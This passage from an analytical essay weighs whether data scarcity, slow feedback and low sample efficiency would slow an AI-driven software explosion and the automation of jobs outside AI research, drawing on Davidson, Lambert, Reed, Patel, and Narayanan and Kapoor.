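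Each improvement could also become more expensive to test if companies have to check that it hasn't weakened a growing number of other skills. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert says that more than 90 per cent of the challenge in doing post-training well is getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. He argues that AI agents are good at improving one score, but that the best researchers make many ideas work together.

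Slow feedback could create a different kind of handicap by adding a fixed time to every step. If each step in the example required two extra months of waiting for results, the steps would take 14, 11 and 8.75 months, and the first ten would take 65 months instead of 45. The steps would keep getting shorter, but none could take less than two months, so progress would eventually settle at a steady pace. Similarly, in Burtsev's model, more research effort can't make the amplification arbitrarily fast unless companies also shorten the time it takes to turn an improvement into a better system.

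Research taste may take especially long to catch up with a new method. The LessWrong post *reinforcement learning agency and taste* names agency as the key factor in why models have lagged on long-term research taste. Agency here means how much control a learner has over its own exploration before it receives feedback. The post also argues that pretraining sets a ceiling that models struggle to exceed. If so, practising with a new method would only partly make up for the lack of text about it, and companies might have to wait for a new pretraining run before their AIs understood the method well.

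Those waits could get shorter. If software efficiency doubles, a company can train an equally capable model in half the time on the same chips. Davidson thinks companies will probably have to reduce the compute they use for training for an explosion to become very fast. They would use some of their efficiency gains to shorten each cycle instead of making the next model as capable as possible.

The handicap could also grow because later inventions are less like anything people have written about. Suppose that work with unfamiliar methods takes twice as long, and that each step replaces a fifth of the remaining familiar methods. The handicap would rise from 1 to 1.2, 1.36 and 1.49, approaching a limit of 2 as the familiar methods run out. The steps would take 12, 10.8, 9.2 and 7.5 months, so progress would keep accelerating. Progress is more likely to stop accelerating if each new generation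 of methods is harder to learn than the last.

If a company's AIs use unfamiliar methods badly, avoiding those methods could still be worse than accepting the slowdown. In Burtsev's model, progress within a single paradigm gets harder as researchers use up its opportunities, until R falls below 1 and progress stops amplifying itself. A new architecture or training method can start another period of amplification. Burtsev did not estimate when this would happen, and his parameter values are illustrative. But a company that uses only familiar methods could run out of good ideas within them.

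Lambert and Reed both doubt that automated researchers will be good at finding new paradigms. If they are right, the equal-handicap argument leaves out the larger problem, because it assumes that AIs will keep making major discoveries and will only have trouble learning to use them.

### What could make it shrink

The paradigm tax comes from low sample efficiency, so it should fall as AIs learn new methods from fewer examples. If the extra 50 per cent in the example halved at each step, the steps would take 18, 11.3 and 7.6 months, and the total would be about 58 months instead of 72. Progress would start more slowly than it would without the tax, but accelerate more sharply.

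Having to learn new concepts might even become an advantage for AI. Davidson credits Carl Shulman with the point that people must also work hard to learn them, and nobody has years of experience with a newly invented technique. An AI with good sample efficiency could read everything about the technique and practise it in thousands of copies at once. However, Davidson expects this only late in the explosion, so the need to learn new concepts could still slow the early steps.

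It is unclear whether sample efficiency has been rising. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that recent progress may have come mostly from giving models more and better data. He points out that an educated person does not need a hundred teachers to learn a new programming language, while models need an enormous amount of material even after pretraining. In RL, a model may attempt a task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would practise a textbook problem once or twice.

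Patel also calculates that larger models would not solve the problem. By the standard formula for loss, even an infinitely large model would need about a tenth as much data to do equally well. That falls far short of human sample efficiency, so closing the gap would take new learning methods. Patel leaves open whether AIs that learn so inefficiently could invent them.

A reader who commented on the Forethought essay develops this into a serious objection. The reader thinks an explosion may be difficult or impossible before AI has roughly human sample efficiency, because research taste has to keep up as the field changes. Researchers whose judgement is a year out of date will choose the wrong experiments, and the AIs would have to learn what matters in a new field from very few results. They would need better learning methods to keep their taste current, but finding those methods would require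 good taste.

Davidson thinks human researchers will become obsolete only fairly deep into the explosion, so at first they could help with this by learning from the AIs' early results and directing the search for better learning methods. But people can't absorb a new paradigm every few weeks. So the AIs' sample efficiency would have to improve substantially before research became too fast for people to follow, and nobody knows whether it would.

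Companies could measure the tax before then by leaving a technique such as mixture of experts out of a model's training data, much as they could leave out a programming language to test a learning algorithm. They would then give the model only the original paper on the technique and measure how much worse it is at research with that technique than a model trained on the full dataset. Repeating the test with several generations of models would show whether the gap is closing. If the gap stayed the same while the models improved at everything else, the paradigm tax would be a bigger threat to acceleration than Davidson expects.

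### Lambert's case for steadier progress

Lambert expects AI progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He accepts that models will become central to building their successors, but thinks friction will increase as companies add compute and agents. In the example, linear progress would mean steps of equal length, so the handicap would have to grow about 1.33-fold with each step. Lambert does not estimate a rate, and most of the friction he describes has little to do with data.

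Lambert does suggest one problem that may come partly from training data. Thousands of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, so each added model helps less. He also argues that human supervision limits how many agents are useful. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 tasks for agents every day. AIs could set the tasks instead, though Lambert thinks they would soon run into the same difficulty. Company leaders would also still decide who gets expensive computing power.

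Lambert supports his forecast with Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a complexity brake, which holds that further progress gets harder as scientists understand more about intelligence. In 2025, he also wrote on Interconnects that each new task was getting more expensive to solve. These are reasons to doubt that r is above 1, but r already accounts for improvements getting harder to find. Counting the same difficulty again as a growing data handicap would exaggerate the slowdown. This difficulty would make the handicap grow only if data problems made research get harder more quickly than past trends suggest.

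Recent progress does not settle the disagreement. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic fits Davidson's view, but Lambert also expected 2026 to feel like a huge step. He thinks AI will automate engineering and then routine model research, such as choosing settings and running small experiments. They disagree mainly about what happens after that, since Lambert sees no equally simple way to get another large gain, while Davidson expects the AIs to find one.

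## Data limits on takeoff outside AI research

If the software loop keeps accelerating, it will produce AIs that are extremely good at AI research. They might still be bad at nursing, accounting or running a restaurant, because a company can train AIs to find better algorithms without any data on those jobs. A data shortage could therefore leave takeoff fast inside the AI companies and slow everywhere else.

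### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues allow for this outcome by separating narrow capabilities from broad ones. In their model, only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so the condition for accelerating algorithmic progress does not include broad ones. They call this clean split a strong simplification. They think an acceleration in narrow capabilities could plausibly extend to much of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and would then affect the economy very unevenly.

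For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, better algorithms have to keep improving them. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms now raises broad capabilities by 0.5 per cent. If AIs lack data on most jobs, this effect could shrink over time, because new algorithms would mostly make AIs better at work they already have data on. Broad capabilities would then accelerate only if algorithmic progress sped up enough to more than offset the shrinking effect.

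In the earlier example of an accelerating loop, where the elasticities added up to 1.2, algorithms improve about 15 per cent faster after each doubling of their efficiency. If each doubling weakened the effect of algorithmic progress on broad capabilities by 10 per cent, those capabilities would still improve about 3 per cent faster. If it weakened the effect by 20 per cent, they would improve about 8 per cent more slowly, even though the research loop was speeding up.

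Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate how fast the effect would shrink. They find it plausible that ordinary scaling could make AI better than people at designing algorithms while a lack of data still limited its practical work, since computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks.

### The premises of "The Goodhart Singularity"

Reed argues in detail that better algorithms alone would do little for most jobs. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He expects AIs that improve themselves inside a data centre to keep raising their test scores without becoming much better at the work the tests are meant to measure.

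Reed starts from the premise that AIs, like people, get good at what they practise. As evidence, he points to AIs' uneven abilities. He writes that a model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be nowhere near able to practise law. He also cites Mechanize's account of how it builds RL environments, in which one engineer spends a week fixing a single failure observed in a leading model. Reed thinks that if RL taught general skills, the AI companies would have shown it by now.

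His second premise is that for most tasks, nobody has a record of the work being done. He asks how good AI would be at coding if the internet had never existed, and guesses that people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours making up for the missing data. He thinks most jobs lack such data today. The web has many descriptions of jobs and much advice about them, but it rarely shows the steps a worker takes. Code is the main exception because the written program is the work.

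Reed illustrates this with the card game Dominion. Claude can write convincing strategy advice for it but isn't great at playing it, and he compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. The example is weaker than it looks because Dominion has published rules, so an AI that can program could write a simulator and practise against itself. Restaurants are a better example because nobody can write down the rules that determine whether one succeeds.

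Reed then argues, as he does about AI research, that sample efficiency can't help where there is no data. He is confident, for instance, that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. He doubts that a future Claude could design a better drone from start to finish without hearing from soldiers at the front or seeing its first prototypes crash.

That is probably true, but a human engineer would need the same feedback. New employees also start with no experience of the job and gain it by doing it. An AI has no data from the job only until it starts work. After that, its sample efficiency determines whether it needs to see ten crashes or ten million.

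AIs could practise in simulations instead of the real world, but Reed doubts that they could tell whether a simulation was teaching them the right thing. He cites the blogger Scott Alexander's suggestion that the only real test of an AI's ability to run restaurants would be to have it open one. Transformer calls the problem a catch-22, because models don't understand messy environments well enough to simulate them and can't learn to understand them without data from them. A company could still build a rough simulation and correct it against a small amount of real data, though each correction would take time outside the data centre.

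Reed's last premise, which he calls more speculative, is that some of the necessary information doesn't exist until a market produces it, an idea he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. People reveal what they want by what they buy, and even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator can't look up a choice that nobody has made. Reed compares this to the board game Twilight Imperium, for which he spends weeks planning strategies that collapse within minutes of playing with other people.

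Human entrepreneurs don't have this information either. They launch products and see what happens, so the premise doesn't show that AIs would be worse at business than people. But the lack of information does limit how far AIs could get ahead of people without trying things out. Reed also cites Herbie Bradley's point that the mix of tasks in the economy may shift as companies deploy AI, which would make data collected before deployment out of date.

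He concludes that superintelligence in most fields other than coding will depend on AI working throughout the economy. As an alternative, he considers AI companies recreating parts of the economy themselves, for example by building factories and having the workers wear cameras. His premises make a good case that AIs would have to leave the data centre to master most jobs, but they don't establish how long mastery would then take, which depends on how fast AIs learn on the job.

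### Patel on learning at work

Dwarkesh Patel thinks that today's AIs most lack the ability to learn on the job. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell). An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be taught to do that. Patel thought the reply missed the point, because her laboratory prepares slides in its own way and it would not pay to build a separate training process for each such task. He thinks people are valuable as workers because nobody has to build these training processes for them.

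In a 2026 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel writes that the current approach to training requires at least hundreds of experts for each skill. Data suppliers advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, for example, or to write realistic reviews of company mergers. Patel accepts that this can be profitable for common tasks, because a company trains the model once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. The approach works badly for tasks that vary between offices or from day to day.

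Patel expects the solution to be continual learning, in which AIs keep acquiring skills as they work. Copies of a model would do different jobs and send what they learned back to a central model. He had already suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that this could produce a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" even without a software explosion. In this scenario, progress is fast because the AIs learn from working throughout the economy.

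In December 2025 he thought that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. That estimate depended on his view that automated researchers without a child's basic learning abilities were very unlikely to figure out how to achieve it. His later essay leaves open whether they could. If they could do so during a software explosion, human-level continual learning might arrive much sooner than he expected.

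### What self-driving cars show

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to learn most real-world work slowly even if its methods improve quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero. In both cases, a better system gathers better data, which then improves the system. This process took a few hours for AlphaZero but has taken more than two decades for self-driving cars, because safety limited how much developers could expand road tests after each improvement.

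Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss two reasons for such delays: developers have to wait for real-world data, and people may not want to be test subjects for a system that still has faults. Real roads also produce situations that developers don't foresee. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot and honked at one another in the middle of the night.

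A better learning algorithm would remove only part of this delay. Waymo needed so much data partly because its software learns far less from an hour of driving than a teenager does. But even a perfect learner would need a long record on the road to prove that it was safe, because serious accidents are rare. In much office work, mistakes can be caught before they do harm, since a person can check a draft contract before anyone signs it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that mistakes in booking travel or serving customers, though less serious than car crashes, are still costly enough to make it hard for AIs to learn by trial and error.

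Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations rely on unwritten knowledge, so AI may have to learn complex tasks separately in each one. In a later guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they say their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because its benefits and risks arise when people deploy it.

Part of their case is about adoption and has little to do with data. Factories waited almost 40 years for the full productivity gains from electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and working practices. Patel disagrees. He thinks people blame slow adoption for what is really a lack of ability in current models. He argues that an AI that learned like a person would be easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read all of a company's messages in minutes and the employer could copy one that had already proved itself. If he is right, most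 of the delay would end soon after AIs could learn on the job.

### Whether learning algorithms transfer

In the Forethought essay, Davidson agrees with the sceptics that trained models transfer poorly. For example, a network trained on chess cannot play Go. But he argues that learning algorithms transfer very well, and he expects a software explosion to produce a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as a person. AI companies could then use it to train models for each job from a modest amount of data, even if that data were as messy as the data people learn from.

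In his view, companies could get such a learner by improving training algorithms, improving in-context learning, finding a new paradigm, or having AIs turn a little real data into a lot of synthetic practice. He thinks the in-context route would require models that think in a richer medium than words. He is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human sample efficiency, but he expects some combination of these methods to do so.

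Davidson supports his claim about transfer with AlphaZero, the transformer and human beings. AlphaZero is the weakest of these examples. The same algorithm mastered chess and Go, but both games have exact rules and a clear result, and a program can practice by playing itself as often as it needs to. AlphaZero's success shows that an algorithm can transfer between very similar problems. AlphaZero still had to learn each game separately, with far more practice than a person gets.

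The transformer is a more impressive case, because engineers developed it for text and then found that it also worked for images, audio and robot control. However, it needed a lot of data for each of these. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, whereas millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough to teach AIs complex, open-ended tasks. The transformer is therefore evidence that one architecture can work in almost any field, but not that a learner that needs little data in one field will need little in another.

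People are the best evidence for that. Davidson points out that evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, yet people also use it to do string theory. Patel disputes the objection that people need little data only because evolution has already trained them. He argues that the human genome has no room for the equivalent of a trained model, because it is about 3 gigabytes and the largest models take up terabytes. He thinks it more likely that evolution found good settings and goals for learning. This supports Davidson, since a fairly small set of inherited rules seems to be enough for a wide range of work.

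Reed draws a different lesson from evolution, which he says found a good learning algorithm by testing learners on a diverse set of problems. He asks how AIs in a data centre could compare algorithms without such a set.

Life on the savanna may have prepared humans surprisingly well for office work. Early humans had to deal with other people's hidden motives, late or missing feedback, and mistakes they couldn't undo. Many jobs have these features, but computer tasks with automatic scoring mostly don't. Humans started with messy problems and later learned to solve the cleaner ones of mathematics. A learner that AIs had selected for its performance on clean problems would have to go in the opposite direction, which might be harder.

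Davidson answers that AI companies can test for transfer, which evolution never did. They could develop a learner on coding and mathematics, then see how quickly it learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or an awkward government IT system. They could also try it on a few real jobs and keep improving it until it transferred well.

Choosing a learning algorithm should take much less real data than teaching an AI every job. Testing each candidate algorithm on 50 varied jobs might be enough to predict how it would do on thousands of others. AI companies can also use some real work of their own. Reed accepts that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer in coding and in some marketing, communications and legal work, so his objection is weaker than it would be against a company completely cut off from the economy. The objection is more convincing for jobs with slow feedback,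 because a company could not run many rounds of tests on them in a few months.

### How much data each job would need

Davidson estimates that collecting the data could be quick if everyone cooperated. For each job, 1,000 people would record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. This would produce about 333 person-years of experience, which he rounds down to 300.

If a job takes five years to learn well, 333 person-years is 67 times the experience a person needs, but it is very little for a current model. At 2,000 working hours a year, the recordings would last about 670,000 hours, less than the millions of hours of robot demonstrations that have so far been insufficient. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, the recordings would contain about 1.3 billion words, while frontier models train on tens of trillions of tokens. The four-month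 estimate therefore depends heavily on the software explosion producing a much better learner first.

Recordings of an expert show what the expert did, but not what would have happened if the expert had acted differently, so AIs would still need time to practise and make mistakes. For skills specific to one role, Davidson accepts that an AI might have to shadow the only person who has them, which would be slower.

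Records can also be misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly relying on the doctor's diagnosis.

Recordings can also miss rare events. This table shows the chance that 333 person-years of recordings would include at least one, assuming such events happen at random.

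| How often one worker meets the event | Expected number in the recordings | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 333 | almost certain |
| Once in a 40-year career | 8 | over 99.9% |
| Once in 1,000 years of work | 0.33 | 28% |
| Once in 10,000 years of work | 0.03 | 3% |

The recordings would cover what an experienced worker has seen, but would probably miss an event that only one worker in 25 encounters in a career. People often cope with such events by reasoning from general knowledge, and an AI that generalised as well as they do could too. But it would be hard to prove this before trusting the AI with an aircraft or an operating theatre.

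Wide deployment would fill the gaps quickly. A million copies working at human speed would gain 670,000 hours of experience in about 40 minutes. In a year of normal working hours, they would encounter the rarest event in the table about 100 times. Patel expects the benefit to shrink as more copies are deployed, because the first 1,000 AI consultants would learn a great deal on the job and the next 1,000 would learn less, according to a passage that a commenter quotes on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. That seems right for consulting. Rare cases matter much more in driving or medicine, but people would be reluctant to deploy a million copies that had not yet learned to handle them.

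### Firms that refuse to share

Davidson is more worried that organisations will refuse to hand over their data. A company's private records may give it its advantage over competitors, and an AI that learned from them could end up working for those competitors. AI suppliers currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

He thinks a high enough price could change this, since AI could create far more value from the data than its owner could alone. An AI company could pay with its own shares. But in the notes to the Forethought essay, Davidson explains how a deal might fail even if everyone could gain from it. He imagines three companies, selling bread, butter and cheese, that each make $1 a year. If all three sold their data, the industry would make $9. If only two did, the industry would make $5, and the third company could take $4 of that because it controlled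 the missing ingredient.

Each company would make more by holding out for $4 than by accepting $3, an equal share of the $9. But if one held out, the two sellers would get only $1 between them, less than the $2 they make now, so they wouldn't sell either. All three could end up keeping their data. Davidson doesn't know how realistic this is.

He has more confidence in exclusive deals, in which the AI company trains a separate model that works only for the firm that supplied the data. This protects the firm's advantage but gives the model much less to learn from. A firm that recorded 20 accountants for four months would produce under seven person-years of data, and at that rate would need almost 17 years to reach 333. Seven person-years might be enough for a model that learned as well as a person does, but not for models like today's.

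Even exclusive deals could fail if employees resisted being replaced or the firm didn't trust the AI company. Davidson doubts the law would be a strong barrier, because firms already let cloud providers handle sensitive data and could train a model without the data leaving their own systems. But he expects legal delays in heavily regulated industries.

Competition would put pressure on firms that refused, since a rival that used AI could undercut them. This pressure is much weaker for a public hospital, a court or a monopoly. Reed thinks the owners of data have far more power than they realise and should use it. If they did, AI companies could respond by going into business themselves, one industry at a time. They would then need no one's permission, but they would have to find customers and build up experience from nothing.

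### Outcomes that take years

Recording more people doesn't help when a decision's results take years to appear. Transformer asks how anyone could train an AI to run a company successfully for decades when even people can't predict how to do it. A thousand managers recorded for four months would make many decisions, but the recordings would end before anyone knew whether the most important ones were right.

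Archives could supply some of the missing results. A company could give its AI the plans, messages and accounts from old projects and have it predict how they turned out. Human managers see only a few long projects through to the end, so an AI that studied thousands might judge such projects better than people do. It would still lack evidence about strategies nobody had tried.

Science also faces data limits. Chan and colleagues warn that progress in biology may have to rely on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive than in AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society will not, and should not, let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people, from drug tests to economic policy. An article in Transformer suggests that an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing, and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also expects delays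 because some experiments have to be done one after another.

Such delays slow discoveries more than the automation of existing jobs. An AI could learn to do everything a medical researcher does today and still have to wait for a trial to finish, just as the researcher would.

### One year or several decades

Davidson guesses that AI will need no more than a year after the software explosion ends to learn most of the work done in competitive industries. According to Transformer, sceptics think the big changes will take longer, perhaps five years, perhaps 20 or more. These estimates are hard to compare because they measure different things.

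| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Within a year of the software explosion | AI learning to automate most work in competitive industries |
| Transformer, reporting Reed's view | Several years longer than optimists expect | Length of takeoff |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 5 to 10 years from December 2025 | Human-level continual learning |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 10 to 20 years from December 2025 | AI that could fully automate about 95 per cent of knowledge jobs |
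| Knight First Amendment Institute | Decades | Transformative effects on the economy and society |

Davidson and Patel count from different starting points. Davidson's year begins when the software explosion ends. If that happened in 2034, the year would finish in 2035, at the early end of Patel's range for automating knowledge work. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate, the longest, includes the time organisations take to change how they work. Prospect reports that they expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, even if language models keep improving quickly. AI could therefore learn most jobs within a year, as Davidson expects, while many employers took much longer to use it.

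A year leaves little time for setbacks. If recording took four months, companies would have eight months to negotiate access, train the models and fix whatever went wrong, for thousands of jobs at once. This looks possible for bookkeeping or customer support, where the work is digital, many firms do similar things and mistakes show up quickly. A year looks much too short for jobs in which the important data takes years to appear or belongs to a few owners who are unwilling to share it.

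Companies could save time by starting to collect data before the software explosion ended. The slower economic loops that Cunningham and colleagues describe would also help, because economic growth generates new data. Firms that use AI for the easy parts of a job would create records of how people handle the rest. If the owners of the first industries to automate let others learn from the results, later industries could therefore be easier to automate.
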